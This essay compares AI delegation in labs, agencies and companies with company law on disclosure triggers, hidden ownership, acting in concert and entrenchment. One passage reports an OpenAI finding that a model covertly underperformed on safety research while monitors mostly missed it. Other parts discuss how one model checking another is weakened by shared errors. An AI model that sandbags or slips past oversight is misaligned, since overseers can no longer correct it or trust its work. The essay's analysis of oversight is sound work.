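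DeepMind's statements show how hard such numbers are to interpret. In October the laboratory reported that AI had not significantly sped up its progress. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in an interview published on 29 November that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. AI might be improving the models without speeding up progress, or the situation may have changed in the few weeks between the statements, and outsiders have no way to tell.

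OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much the company's agents can do alone. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents working without human help finished 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. The agents passed 79 per cent of the tasks that involved checking on training runs, but failed 75 per cent of complex programming tasks on the software that runs finished models. OpenAI says that people remain central to the work. These figures set a rough limit on how much OpenAI could sensibly delegate today, but they don't show how much it does delegate, because an agent that can finish a task alone may not have permission to act on the result.

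Observers disagree about how significant this is. According to *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, some see a step towards fully automated research, which people might struggle to understand and control, while others see a mundane extension of existing software tools. Better data would help settle the disagreement. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes to publish how much of its research AI performs and how well people oversee the agents, and plans to let outside evaluators check.

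AI also does some of the checking. The Decoder reports that an automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Anthropic's chatbot site. The company's existing process had missed all of these bugs, so the automated reviewer would have been a useful addition. The figure does not show that it could replace the existing process, because it excludes the bugs that process had already caught.

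Checks of this kind work best on accidental errors, like those of the benefits office's tool. In November 2026 OpenAI reported, in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without saying so, and that the company's monitors had mostly missed it. OpenAI's staff could have overruled the model or redone the work, but only if they had known there was something to correct. Planting a wrong date would reveal little about whether reviewers could recognise a weak effort that looked like a good one.

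### Ordinary companies and government

Outside the AI industry, there is plenty of data on AI use but very little on control. When businesses connected Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to their own software, Anthropic classified 77 per cent of the uses as automation, often of an entire task, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic* (2025). A few months later, Anthropic found that conversations with Claude were split almost evenly between automation and working together, with slightly more of the latter, according to Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026).

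The two results do not show that people were taking work back, because businesses that build Claude into their software have usually decided to automate something, while people who chat with it often have not. A task can also count as automation in this sense without AI making a decision. One example in the Axios report is a request to translate a text into French, which leaves the person as much in charge as before. The classification could be the same if the text were a refusal letter that Claude had also decided to send.

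EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) summarises an April 2026 report by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who studied more than 20 companies in four groups of industries. Where companies had introduced AI, workers spent more of their time supervising automated systems and less operating processes by hand. The researchers found no consistent change in the skills the jobs required.

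This fits the view that people's work will shift towards supervision. The workers can presumably step in, since the companies call their work supervision, but their catch rate could be 70 per cent or 5 per cent. EconoTimes also mentions a 2026 position paper by Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi, who argue that people may pay less attention when an AI agent repeatedly asks for approval. The behaviour of Anthropic's testers was consistent with that argument.

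Governments mostly measure their use of AI by counting systems. The US Government Accountability Office (2025), in *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies*, found that 11 agencies listed 571 uses of AI in 2023 and 1,110 in 2024. Uses of generative AI, which writes text or makes images, rose from 32 to 282. Delegation could have grown much faster or slower than these counts, because a tool that tidies up meeting notes and a tool that recommends who should get a benefit each count as one use. The count could even fall while delegation grew, if an agency merged ten small tools into one that did far more.

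An inventory would be more informative if each entry recorded what the system may decide, how many cases it handles and how often officials change the result. If an entry for "visa processing" didn't record what the system may decide, it would look the same whether the software could only approve applicants' eligibility, as in Canada, or could also refuse them.

### Seats, titles and votes

A few organisations have given AI a formal position, which attracts far more attention than using it as a drafting tool. In 2014 a Hong Kong investment firm, Deep Knowledge Ventures, announced it had appointed an algorithm called VITAL to its board. Hong Kong law did not recognise VITAL as a director, so in practice it was an observer. But the human directors agreed to make only investments that VITAL supported, according to Nikkei Asian Review's *Artificial intelligence gets a seat in the boardroom* (2017).

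VITAL therefore had what Varottil calls negative control, the power to block a decision but not to make one. This power came from the directors' agreement, and VITAL would have had it even without the title. The directors could presumably have dropped the agreement at any time. Abu Dhabi's International Holding Company gave its AI system only a non-voting observer's seat in 2024. Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, went further in 2025 and announced an AI board member that could vote. One vote matters little if the human directors agree, though it could be decisive when they are evenly split.

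In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as the minister who would handle public procurement, the awarding of state contracts to private firms. Rama said that decisions on tenders would move from the ministries to Diella step by step. A presidential decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, so formal authority stayed with a person.

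Effective control of Albanian tenders depends on factors such as who writes the criteria, who can change the software and whether anyone examines its choices before the state signs, none of which the AI system's title settles. The system has effective control if officials can reverse any award but never do. If Rama's office can adjust the settings unobserved, control lies with that office, and the title mainly makes this harder to see.

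Shareholder voting is a less conspicuous case that bears directly on control of companies. Asset managers vote on the shares they hold for savers, often at thousands of shareholder meetings a year. Many have relied on proxy advisers, firms that research each resolution and recommend how to vote. In January 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that JPMorgan's asset management arm would stop using these advisers for American companies and use an internal AI platform called Proxy IQ instead. The platform was to analyse data from more than 3,000 annual meetings and make recommendations to the portfolio managers, who could vote differently.

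Only some of this is new delegation, because the managers already took advice from outsiders. The manager may even have gained control, since it can change its own platform but could not change a proxy adviser's research. The savers who bear the consequences have no more say than before. How often portfolio managers depart from the recommendations, particularly on close votes, is what matters to these savers, and a figure for that would be more useful than the announcement.

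### People's own decisions

Individuals delegate too, for instance by asking a chatbot how to answer a message from their spouse. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (*Who's in Charge?*, 2026) looked for harm from this in 1.5 million conversations on Anthropic's consumer site from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, and the other two had helped write "Gradual Disempowerment".

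The researchers call a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not truly their own, or their actions conflict with their values. A transcript rarely shows what someone values, so they mainly rated each conversation's potential to have such effects, from none to severe. They also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as regret over a message the AI had written. The last column of the table includes conversations where the potential was only moderate.

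| Kind of distortion | A severe case | Severe potential | Signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | The AI confirms a delusion or makes up information | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to the AI | 0.01% to 0.076% | None found |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 0.01% to 0.076% | 0.018% |

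Severe cases are rare, but Sharma and colleagues calculate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 in the first row alone. Rates vary widely by subject. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with about 5 per cent of those on health and below 1 per cent of those on software development, which made up around 40 per cent of all conversations.

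An AI model did the rating. It came within one level of human raters more than 95 per cent of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so the model could still confuse moderate cases with severe ones. The figures for actual harm are probably too low, because people who regret following advice seldom return to the same conversation to report it.

The AI rarely forced its advice on users. In the most worrying conversations about actions, users typically asked what to do or say, got a complete script and accepted it with a word like "perfect". Some returned for the next instruction dozens of times. Users could have ignored the advice, and a few later wished they had, saying things like "I should have listened to my own intuition". Sharma and colleagues don't treat deference as harmful in itself, since a patient loses nothing by following a good doctor's advice.

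Conversations with at least moderate potential also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. The data come from conversations on which users chose to leave feedback, so the increase may reflect a change in who leaves feedback or in how much people trust AI. The researchers do not claim to know the cause.

In the same feedback data, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with at least moderate potential for distortion. Some of those ratings may have been deserved, since people can have good reasons to hand over a decision. But companies use such ratings to train their models, which could teach the models to encourage the deference that users reward. An agency that chose a drafting tool by asking its staff which one they liked best could also end up with one that encourages deference.

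## Disclosure triggers and hidden control

AI companies and government agencies mostly choose what to publish about how much they have delegated to AI. Investors building up stakes in American companies had much the same freedom until 1968, when Congress made them report large holdings. A disclosure trigger is a level or event at which someone must publicly report a holding or a change in it.

### The American rule

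In the United States, an investor who acquires beneficial ownership of more than 5 per cent of a listed company's voting shares must normally file Schedule 13D with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) within five business days. Beneficial ownership roughly means the power to vote or sell shares, whoever's name is on the register. It also covers shares that the investor has the right to acquire within 60 days. The filing deadline was ten calendar days until February 2024, when the change made by the SEC's *Modernization of Beneficial Ownership Reporting* (2023) took effect.

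Suppose an investor with 4.8 per cent of a company buys another 0.4 per cent on Monday 2 March 2026. The deadline runs from the day of the trade, even if the shares arrive later, so the form is due by 10 p.m. Eastern time on Monday 9 March. The investor must state who they are, where the money came from, what they have bought and sold in the past 60 days, and any contracts they have concerning the shares. They must also give their reasons for buying and any plans, such as a merger, a sale of assets or a change of directors.

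After that, the investor has two business days to report any material change, such as buying or selling another 1 per cent of the shares. A change of mind can also be material. SEC staff (2017) give an example in guidance last updated in November 2026. An investor with 6 per cent has reported having no plans, while reserving the right to make some. If the investor then decides to take the company private and hires a bank to work out the terms, it must amend the form, even if it has not yet approached the company's managers.

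The trigger doesn't depend on intentions. In another of the staff's examples, a customer tells a broker to buy up to 4.9 per cent of a company, and the broker buys more than 5 per cent by mistake. The customer must still file, even after refusing to pay for the extra shares and ordering the broker to sell them.

A shareholder who has given an investment adviser all authority over their shares must keep reporting their holding if they can take that authority back within 60 days. An agency might also have the right to cancel a software contract within 60 days, but its staff might not be able to take over the software's work by then.

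### Investors who say they are passive

Many large shareholders do not want to run companies, and the SEC lets them file a shorter form, Schedule 13G. The table shows who files which form.

| Investor above 5% | Form | First report due | What the investor must say about control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institution such as a bank, insurer or fund manager | 13G | 45 days after the end of the quarter, or sooner above 10% | Declare no purpose or effect of influencing it |
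| Other passive investor below 20% | 13G | Five business days | Declare no purpose or effect of influencing it |
| Exempt investor, such as one who has bought no more than 2% in twelve months | 13G | 45 days after the end of the quarter | Nothing |
| Anyone else | 13D | Five business days | State purpose and plans |

Deciding what counts as influencing control is difficult. In February 2025 the SEC's staff advised that a fund can tell managers what it thinks about an issue, and how that view might affect its votes, without losing the right to file the short form. It may lose that right if it presses them to act, for example by recommending that they drop a poison pill and implying that it will otherwise vote against the company's directors.

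But managers can infer a threat that a shareholder hasn't made. Suppose a fund with 8 per cent of the votes says that it dislikes poison pills and considers them when voting on directors. A manager worried about the next election may respond as if the fund had threatened to vote against the board.

The guidance made funds more careful about what they said. Freedman, Mantel and Astore (2026), in *SEC Issues New Guidance Clarifying Ability of Schedule 13G Filers to Engage*, write that it broadly discouraged conversations between large passive shareholders and both companies and dissident investors. In September 2026, SEC staff therefore described some safer conversations. A fund can ask a company to clarify its public statements, or tell someone campaigning for shareholders' votes how the fund's views might affect its vote. It can also usually accept a company's invitation to discuss its votes.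 Who starts a conversation now matters more, although the same words may affect managers in the same way whoever starts it.

For AI, an effect test would be more useful than a purpose test. A drafting tool has no purpose of its own, and an agency may intend it only to help, but we can't tell from either fact how often referees rewrite its drafts.

The 2 per cent exemption is a bigger gap. An investor who starts with nothing and buys 2 per cent a year passes 5 per cent in the third year and reaches 28 per cent in the fourteenth, which could be enough to choose the board of a company with scattered shareholders. The investor has to report the stake on the short form but never has to disclose a plan to take control.

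Exempt investors tend to have large stakes. In 2022 the median holding in their first reports was 15 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for institutions and for other passive investors, according to the SEC. They had not necessarily built these stakes gradually, since the group also includes people who already held their shares when the company came under the reporting rules.

### What disclosure is for, and what it costs

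Australia's Eggleston principles explain unusually clearly why shareholders need to know about such stakes. In 1969, a committee chaired by Sir Richard Eggleston recommended that shareholders have four things: the buyer's name, enough time, enough information and an equal opportunity to share in any benefits. Da Silva Rosa and colleagues judged creeping against aims that come from these principles.

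Disclosure can give shareholders the buyer's name, information and time to respond, but it cannot guarantee them a share of the benefits. People who depend on an agency need much the same things. They would need to know, early enough to object, which decisions an AI system proposes, how often it is wrong and where the agency plans to use it next.

Australia also uses the principles to deal with methods that nobody foresaw. According to the Takeovers Panel's *Guidance Note 1*, the panel can declare circumstances unacceptable because of their effect on control, or because they conflict with the principles, without finding that anyone broke a specific rule. This flexibility means that investors cannot always know in advance what the panel will accept.

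The best evidence on the benefits of early disclosure comes from the SEC's study of American filings from 2011 to 2021, which separated investors who were only building a stake from those involved in events such as mergers. When stake-builders used the full ten days then allowed, the company's shares typically beat the market by about 3 per cent between the seventh day and the day after the filing. Shareholders who sold just before the filing missed that gain.

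Some of the buyers may have known that a filing was coming. The SEC estimated that sellers lost about $49 million a year to these "informed bystanders" during the days that the new deadline cuts from the filing period. The estimate assumes that all unusual trading by anyone except the filer came from such people, though some traders may only have been reacting to the same public news. Because these losses are transfers between investors, the SEC did not count them as the benefit of the rule. It expected the main benefits to be better-informed prices and more trust in the market, but could not quantify either.

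Earlier disclosure can also discourage investors from looking for badly run companies, because it reduces the profit they make by buying before others catch on. The SEC's figures suggest that the shorter deadline would affect few of them. About 80 per cent of stake-builders had finished buying within five business days, and about 97 per cent had at least nine-tenths of their final stake by then.

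The few investors who were still buying may be disproportionately important. When investors still had more than a quarter of their stake to buy at the new deadline, the shares gained a median of 6.9 per cent between that deadline and the day after the filing, compared with 0.5 per cent when they had finished buying. The investors' own purchases probably caused part of that rise. Even so, the shorter deadline may discourage some of the campaigns that other shareholders would have valued most.

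In 2022, investors filed about 29 per cent of initial Schedule 13D reports late, either because even the old deadline was too short for them or because they ignored it.

### Schaeffler and Porsche

A late report conceals a stake for a few days. With derivatives, an investor can conceal one for months, and often legally.

The usual instrument is a cash-settled total return swap. The bank pays the investor any gain on a company's shares, and the investor pays the bank interest and any loss. The swap doesn't give the investor ownership of the shares, but the bank usually buys them so that its gains cover what it owes. When the investor ends the swap, the bank no longer needs the shares, and the investor is the obvious buyer.

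In July 2008 Schaeffler, a family-owned German bearing maker, announced a bid for Continental, a much larger tyre and car-parts company. German investors then had to report a stake of 3 per cent in shares, or 5 per cent in instruments such as options that gave them a right to shares. Schaeffler had 2.97 per cent in shares and 4.95 per cent in such instruments. It also had cash-settled swaps on about 28 per cent, which brought its total to almost 36 per cent. The banks on the other side of the swaps could have held the matching shares without reporting them, because ten banks with 2.8 per cent each would all have been below the threshold.

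Germany's regulator, BaFin, concluded in August 2008 that Schaeffler had not broken the disclosure rules. Zetzsche (2009) disagrees in *Hidden Ownership in Europe*, arguing that the swaps fell under an existing European rule on shares that one party holds on behalf of another. The case is hard because the banks would have wanted to sell the shares once the swaps ended, so Schaeffler could expect to get them without an agreement that a regulator might find.

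Porsche used derivatives on an even larger scale. In October 2008 it revealed that it held 42.6 per cent of Volkswagen's ordinary shares and cash-settled options on another 31.5 per cent. The state of Lower Saxony owned about 20 per cent, which left less than 6 per cent for everyone else. Many investors had borrowed Volkswagen shares and sold them, betting on a fall, and now had to buy them back. Within two trading days the price rose from about €210 to more than €1,000. Germany began to require disclosure of cash-settled derivatives in 2012.

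### Hidden ownership and empty voting

Hu and Black (2006) described the method in *Empty Voting and Hidden (Morphable) Ownership*, two years before these cases. Hidden ownership is an economic stake, usually held through derivatives, that escapes disclosure and can quickly become votes. Their example is the hedge fund Perry, which held swaps on 16 per cent of a New Zealand company, Rubicon, without reporting them, although the disclosure threshold there was 5 per cent. Before a shareholder vote, Perry ended the swaps and acquired the shares from its dealers, which allowed it to vote them. Perry had not broken New Zealand law.

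Empty voting is Hu and Black's term for having votes in a company but little or no economic stake in it. In 2004 Perry owned seven million shares in King Pharmaceuticals, which another drug company, Mylan, had agreed to buy at a high price. Mylan's own shareholders had to approve the deal. Perry bought 9.9 per cent of Mylan and used derivatives to cancel out any gain or loss on those shares. This made Perry Mylan's largest shareholder, even though it would have profited if Mylan paid too much for King.

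Empty voting isn't always harmful, because votes from borrowed shares may help shareholders remove poor managers. In 2002 the fund Laxey Partners, which wanted to break up British Land, owned about 1 per cent of the company and borrowed 42 million more shares shortly before a vote, which gave it over 9 per cent.

Hidden ownership has a close counterpart in AI. Suppose an agency's drafting tool has a setting that lets it issue rulings without a signature, and the agency has switched that setting off. Officially, the tool only proposes rulings. But a manager facing a backlog could turn the setting on in a minute, without a purchase or a new contract, much as Perry turned its swaps into votes when it needed them.

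The analogy with empty voting is looser. A referee who signs drafts without reading them keeps the formal authority to decide but has lost the knowledge that was supposed to guide the decision, whereas Perry knew exactly what it wanted from its votes.

### What regulators did about swaps

In 2022 the SEC proposed treating holders of certain cash-settled derivatives as owners of the underlying shares if they held the derivatives to influence control. Critics replied that these contracts give no power over votes, and that reporting them as ownership would mislead the market. In 2023 the SEC dropped the proposal and instead issued guidance that, under existing rules, a derivative can count as ownership if it gives the investor power over votes or sales, gives a right to acquire the shares, or forms part of a scheme to avoid reporting. The SEC also clarified that investors who file Schedule 13D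 must list all their derivatives on the company's shares, but this doesn't reveal the swaps of investors who don't have to file.

In July 2026 the SEC's staff applied the same approach to total return swaps. According to the SEC, a standard swap doesn't make the investor an owner of the shares the bank holds, and entering into one isn't in itself evidence of a scheme. There may be a scheme if the investor uses the swap to direct how the bank votes those shares or to arrange in advance to buy them. The investor must also have known that this would give a false impression of a purely financial interest, or have been reckless about it.

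British takeover rules count exposure through swaps as an interest in the underlying shares. If an investor holds 4.9 per cent of a company's shares and has standard cash-settled swaps on another 26 per cent, the City Code treats the investor as interested in 30.9 per cent, enough to trigger a mandatory bid. In the United States the same investor may have nothing to report, because the rules depend on proof of an arrangement with the banks, and the banks' incentives may make such an arrangement unnecessary. However, the British approach will cover some investors who never wanted votes.

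Rules on AI could also count exposure, meaning how many outcomes follow a system's proposals, whatever the contract calls it. This would cover some harmless tools that just work well, but inspectors would not have to prove that anyone meant to hand over control.

### Acting in concert

Investors can also stay below a threshold by dividing a stake among themselves. Takeover law treats them as one investor if they are acting in concert, which means cooperating to obtain or consolidate control. In Britain they must have an agreement or understanding, but it can be informal. Cooperating to defeat someone else's bid also counts there.

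Since people rarely write such understandings down, the British rules presume them in certain relationships. The Takeover Panel's *Presumptions of the definition of "acting in concert" and related matters* (2022) lists close relatives, a company and its directors, and a company and its pension schemes, among others. It also covers two companies if one has 30 per cent or more of the other. Suppose an investor has 14 per cent of a company, the investor's spouse has 9 per cent, and a firm in which the investor has 40 per cent of the votes has 8 per cent. The Panel will treat these as a combined holding of 31 per cent unless the three can show that they are not cooperating. A company can normally rebut the presumption for its pension scheme by showing that an independent manager has complete discretion over voting and trading the scheme's shares.

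American regulators have to find concerted action in each case. They can infer it without an express agreement, from evidence such as a common plan or coordinated purchases. But the SEC says taking similar actions is "not conclusive in and of itself". Shareholders can discuss a company, and even submit a non-binding proposal together, without becoming a group. If an investor who is about to file Schedule 13D tips off others so that they will buy, and they buy because of the tip, the investor and those buyers may form a group.

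The SEC's staff treats large shareholders as a group if they together hire an adviser to talk a company out of a share issue, because they are jointly trying to influence the company. But in November 2026 the staff advised that investors can jointly negotiate the terms of a share purchase, even through the same lawyer, without this alone making them a group. Each must decide independently whether to buy, and they must not be bound to act together afterwards.

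### Advisory tools and unrecorded use

In Poland, a tool meant to advise officials came close to making their decisions. From 2014, job centres used a computer score to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the kinds of help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but they questioned fewer than one in a hundred, according to a 2019 report by AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated decisions. AlgorithmWatch suggested that clerks rarely objected because they had little time, feared trouble with their superiors and assumed that the computer was objective. The low rate could also mean that the sorting was excellent.

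An inventory of AI systems would have included the Polish tool, but it would miss an official who pastes a case into a chatbot and copies the answer. In a 2025 survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, more than half of those who used AI at work said they had avoided revealing it, and a similar proportion said they had presented its output as their own. Much of this use may be trivial, such as tidying an email, and the survey does not show how often AI settled a decision.

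Unrecorded use could still make official figures badly wrong. Suppose an agency reports that AI proposes 20 per cent of its decisions and that reviewers catch 70 per cent of planted errors. Its unchecked share appears to be 6 per cent, which is 30 per cent of 20. If officials quietly let a chatbot propose the outcome in a quarter of the other cases, AI proposes 40 per cent of decisions. If they catch half of the chatbot's errors, those cases add 10 points and the true unchecked share is 16 per cent. The agency cannot measure the catch rate for the chatbot's errors, because it cannot plant errors in drafts it doesn't know about.

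Punishing staff for unrecorded AI use would give them more reason to hide it. Zetzsche suggests enforcing ownership disclosure through leniency programmes like those in antitrust law, which reward companies for reporting their own breaches. An agency could similarly promise not to discipline staff who report how they have been using AI.

### One model in many institutions

An AI model can also stay below a disclosure threshold when it is built into several products. Suppose an agency buys six tools from six vendors, and each tool proposes 4 per cent of the agency's decisions. A rule that applies only to tools proposing at least 5 per cent would cover none of them. If all six run on the same model, that model proposes 24 per cent of the agency's decisions, and the agency may not know it.

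Percentages do not add up across institutions as shareholdings in one company do. If 200 agencies of equal size each let one model propose 4 per cent of their decisions, the model still proposes only 4 per cent of the combined total. But if each agency makes 10,000 decisions a year, a single update to the model could affect 80,000 decisions a year across the agencies, and no agency would see more than 400 of these in its own files.

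Shared errors also leave people with fewer second chances. Suppose five employers each use software that rejects one good applicant in ten. If the errors are independent, all five reject only one good applicant in 100,000. If the employers use the same software in the same way, all five reject one in ten.

Buying AI models from different companies may not make their errors independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random among three wrong answers. Models from the same company tended to share more errors, but the larger and more accurate models shared many even when different companies had made them.

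This also weakens the use of one model to check another. Suppose a checking model gets 5 per cent of all cases wrong, but gets half of the drafting model's errors wrong too. An agency that looked only at the first figure would expect the checker to miss one in 20 of those errors, when it would miss one in two. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes were becoming more similar as models became more capable, and that models acting as judges favoured answers from models similar to themselves.

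Much of this evidence comes from multiple-choice tests, which may exaggerate the problem. Accurate models seldom miss easy questions, so the questions they miss together may be unusually confusing or have a wrong official answer. There are also far more ways to go wrong when drafting a ruling than when choosing from a list, so models may be less likely to make the same mistake.

Even perfectly matching errors would not amount to an agreement. Two copies of a model that reject the same applicant do so because they have the same training and similar instructions, not because either has communicated with the other or adjusted its behaviour to help it. The agencies using them have not made an agreement either, and may not know that they share a model. Similarly, two funds that read the same research and buy the same shares are not acting in concert.

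Company law has good reason to treat shareholders as a group only when they cooperate, since otherwise they would have to report together whenever they happened to think alike. With AI, much of the danger comes from agencies relying on similar systems, even if they don't cooperate. A regulator who looked for an agreement between 200 agencies using the same system would find none, but one faulty update could mislead them all at once.

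The British presumptions are a better guide because they start from a relationship that an inspector can verify. A regulator could presume that tools running on the same AI model will fail together, and count them as one. A vendor could rebut the presumption by running its tool and the others on the same few thousand cases and showing that they seldom make the same mistakes.

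## How control becomes hard to take back

A minister who learns that an AI system determines most of an agency's decisions may still be unable to do much about it. Shareholders can have the same trouble when they want to replace the people who run their company. Company lawyers use the word entrenchment for arrangements that make whoever holds control hard to remove. Some of these arrangements are written into a company's rules, and others are side effects of ordinary business. (A large shareholder can also become harder to remove just by creeping upwards.)

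### Staggered boards, poison pills and special shares

On a staggered board, the directors face election in groups, usually a third of them each year. Suppose a company has nine directors and elects three every May. An investor with 60 per cent of the votes wins three seats in the first May and is still outnumbered six to three. The investor gets a majority only after the second May. In Delaware, shareholders can normally remove the directors of a staggered board early only for cause, such as misconduct, so an investor who gets 60 per cent just after a meeting has to wait nearly two years for a majority of the board. In Britain, Canada and Australia, shareholders can dismiss directors at any time without giving a reason, so staggering the elections protects the board very little.

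A poison pill lets every shareholder buy new shares at a discount, except one whose stake reaches a set level. Say a company has 100 million shares worth $10 each, and its pill takes effect at 20 per cent. An investor buys 20 million shares for $200 million, and the holders of the other 80 million each buy one new share at $5 for each one they own. The company now has $400 million more in cash but 180 million shares, so each is worth about $7.78. The investor's stake has shrunk from 20 to 11 per cent of the votes and has lost about $44 million in value, which has gone to the other shareholders.

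Almost nobody crosses a poison pill's trigger level on purpose. A board can cancel its own pill, so the investor tries to replace the board instead, which takes two elections if the board is staggered. American boards can usually adopt a pill without asking shareholders, so a company that has none today could have one next week. A takeover can still succeed after a board adopts a pill. Twitter's board adopted one against Elon Musk in April 2022 and agreed to sell him the company ten days later.

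Dual-class shares go further because the other shareholders cannot vote out their holder, however many elections pass. In British companies the class with extra votes usually belongs to a founder, according to the law firm Davis Polk. If a founder has 10 million shares with ten votes each and the public has 90 million with one vote each, the founder owns a tenth of the company and has 52.6 per cent of the votes. The extra votes typically end on certain events, such as the founder's death, departure or sale of the shares. Hogan Lovells' *Summary of Takeover Code changes on dual class share structures* gives the example of a "time sunset", which cancels or converts the special shares after a set number of years. When the extra votes end, the founder in this example drops to 10 per cent of the votes.

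### Whether entrenchment does harm

Karpoff and Wittry (2022) report in *Corporate Takeover Defenses* that more than 99 per cent of mature American companies have at least one of six well-known defences. Bebchuk, Cohen and Ferrell (2009), in *What Matters in Corporate Governance?*, chose the six from 24 provisions that seem to favour managers, picking those that institutional investors kept voting against. The six are staggered boards, poison pills, golden parachutes (large payments to managers who lose their jobs in a takeover), limits on shareholders' power to amend the bylaws, a requirement for more than a simple majority to approve a merger, and the same requirement to amend the company's charter. A company's entrenchment index is the number of these defences it has.

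Companies with a higher index had a lower market value relative to their assets. Between 1990 and 2003, an investor who bought companies scoring zero and bet against those scoring five or six would have earned about 7 per cent a year more than the risks would explain. The other eighteen provisions had no such link with value or returns.

Low company value might lead to entrenchment rather than result from it, because managers of struggling companies have more reason to protect themselves. Bebchuk and colleagues tested this using companies' entrenchment scores from 1990. Companies with high scores that year tended to have low value at the end of the period, even after the researchers accounted for their value in 1990. Companies whose scores rose also tended to lose value. The researchers still did not consider the question of causation settled, and the theory they reviewed allows for entrenchment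 to have benefits as well as harms.

In *What Matters in Governance?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017), Martijn Cremers, Saura Masconale and Simone Sepe dispute the index. Using data from 1978 to 2008, they separated the defences that directors can adopt alone from those that need shareholders' approval. Poison pills, golden parachutes and limits on amending the bylaws, all in the first group, were associated with lower company value, while staggered boards and the other two defences in the index were associated with higher value.

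Their explanation is the usual argument for entrenchment. Suppose a company spends heavily for five years on a new drug. Its profits fall, and shareholders cannot tell whether the cause is a good investment or bad management. They may sell cheaply to a bidder or vote the directors out, and directors who expect that will avoid such projects. Shareholders who agree in advance to be patient, by approving a staggered board, may end up better off. Employees and suppliers may also be readier to invest in working with a company whose plans will not change suddenly. Consistent with this, Cremers and colleagues found that defences with shareholder approval were worth more in companies that depended on long-term innovation or on this kind of investment by employees and suppliers.

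This evidence is also correlational, and shareholders may be more willing to approve defences for boards they already have good reason to trust. The underlying data are poor too. One widely used database showed that 89.5 per cent of large companies limited shareholders' power to amend the bylaws in 2016, but when Karthaus, von Meyerinck and Schmid checked, the figure was 38.8 per cent. Golden parachutes may not belong in the index at all, since a manager due a large payment has less reason to fight a takeover, and Karpoff and Wittry report that most evidence shows these payments make takeovers easier.

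The companies' ages may explain part of the disagreement. Johnson, Karpoff and Yi found that takeover defences tended to add value for the first four or five years after a company first sold shares to the public and to reduce it afterwards. Yet companies removed a defence in only 1.3 per cent of the years studied. If that is right, the problem is mainly that companies keep defences after they stop adding value.

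An agency has a similar reason to commit itself to an AI system for a while. Nobody will spend a year cleaning up old records and training staff for a drafting tool that the next minister may cancel after one embarrassing ruling. A commitment of two or three years, approved by people outside the agency, is easy to defend. Research on companies gives more reason to worry about commitments that managers make alone or that never end.

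### Embedded defences

An embedded defence is a term in an ordinary business contract that makes a change of control costly. Such terms are much harder to recognise than a staggered board, which anyone can look up. Arlen and Talley (2003) argue in *Unregulable Defenses and the Perils of Shareholder Choice* that no legal system could practicably regulate many of them.

Suppose a company depends on a patent licence that requires it to pay $120 million if anyone takes control of the company. A buyer who could raise the company's value by $100 million will stay away. But the patent's owner may have had a good reason for the clause, such as fear that a competitor would buy the company, and may have charged less for the licence in return. Arlen and Talley point out that leases, joint ventures, employment agreements and loans contain such clauses too, and that many of them are good for the company.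 A judge reading such a clause usually can't tell whether the managers accepted it to get a better price or to keep their jobs.

They conclude that banning poison pills and staggered boards could leave shareholders worse off than allowing them. Managers would want protection just as much as before, and might turn to embedded defences that cost the company more.

The "poison put" shows how such a term can affect a vote. *The Spirit of Blasius* (Byeff, 2016) describes how it lets lenders call in loans early if most of the board changes without the old board's approval. Shareholders can still legally elect new directors, but doing so may bankrupt the company. In 2013 the board of SandRidge Energy warned that replacing it could force the company to buy back $4.3 billion of debt. A Delaware judge held that the board could withhold its approval of the challengers only if they posed a real danger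 to the company or its lenders.

Courts can therefore strike down some of these clauses. *The Emerging Problem of Embedded Defenses* (Subramanian, 2007) discusses a case in which a federal appeals court struck down parts of United Airlines' agreement with its machinists' union because of their effect on takeovers, and proposes a general approach based on that ruling. But this case and the earlier one reached a judge because somebody was already trying to take control and encountered the clause, whereas most embedded defences work by discouraging people from trying.

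They can also help shareholders. When the software company Oracle made a hostile bid for its rival PeopleSoft in 2003, PeopleSoft promised its customers refunds of several times what they had paid if a buyer cut back support for its products. Oracle first offered $16 a share and eventually paid $26.50. *Regulating Post-Bid Embedded Defenses* uses the case to argue that managers sometimes need to act quickly against a bid without asking shareholders first.

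### How an agency becomes dependent

Dependence on AI is more like an embedded defence than a poison pill or a staggered board. An agency that adopts an AI system makes a series of ordinary decisions about staff, records and contracts, each for a sound business reason. Together these decisions can make it very expensive to stop using the system, usually without anyone intending it. But while the cost of a change-of-control clause is written in the contract, an agency may learn the cost of leaving its AI system only when it tries.

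The loss of experienced staff is the most obvious reason control becomes hard to take back. An agency that needs fewer case officers lets the experienced ones retire or pays them to go. The World Economic Forum opinion piece *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* (2026) criticises organisations for spending heavily on better models while easing out the people best able to govern them. The agency then closes its training course because it is hiring nobody. Even if it keeps the course open, trainees may have little to practise on, because the system first took over the simple cases on which people used to learn.

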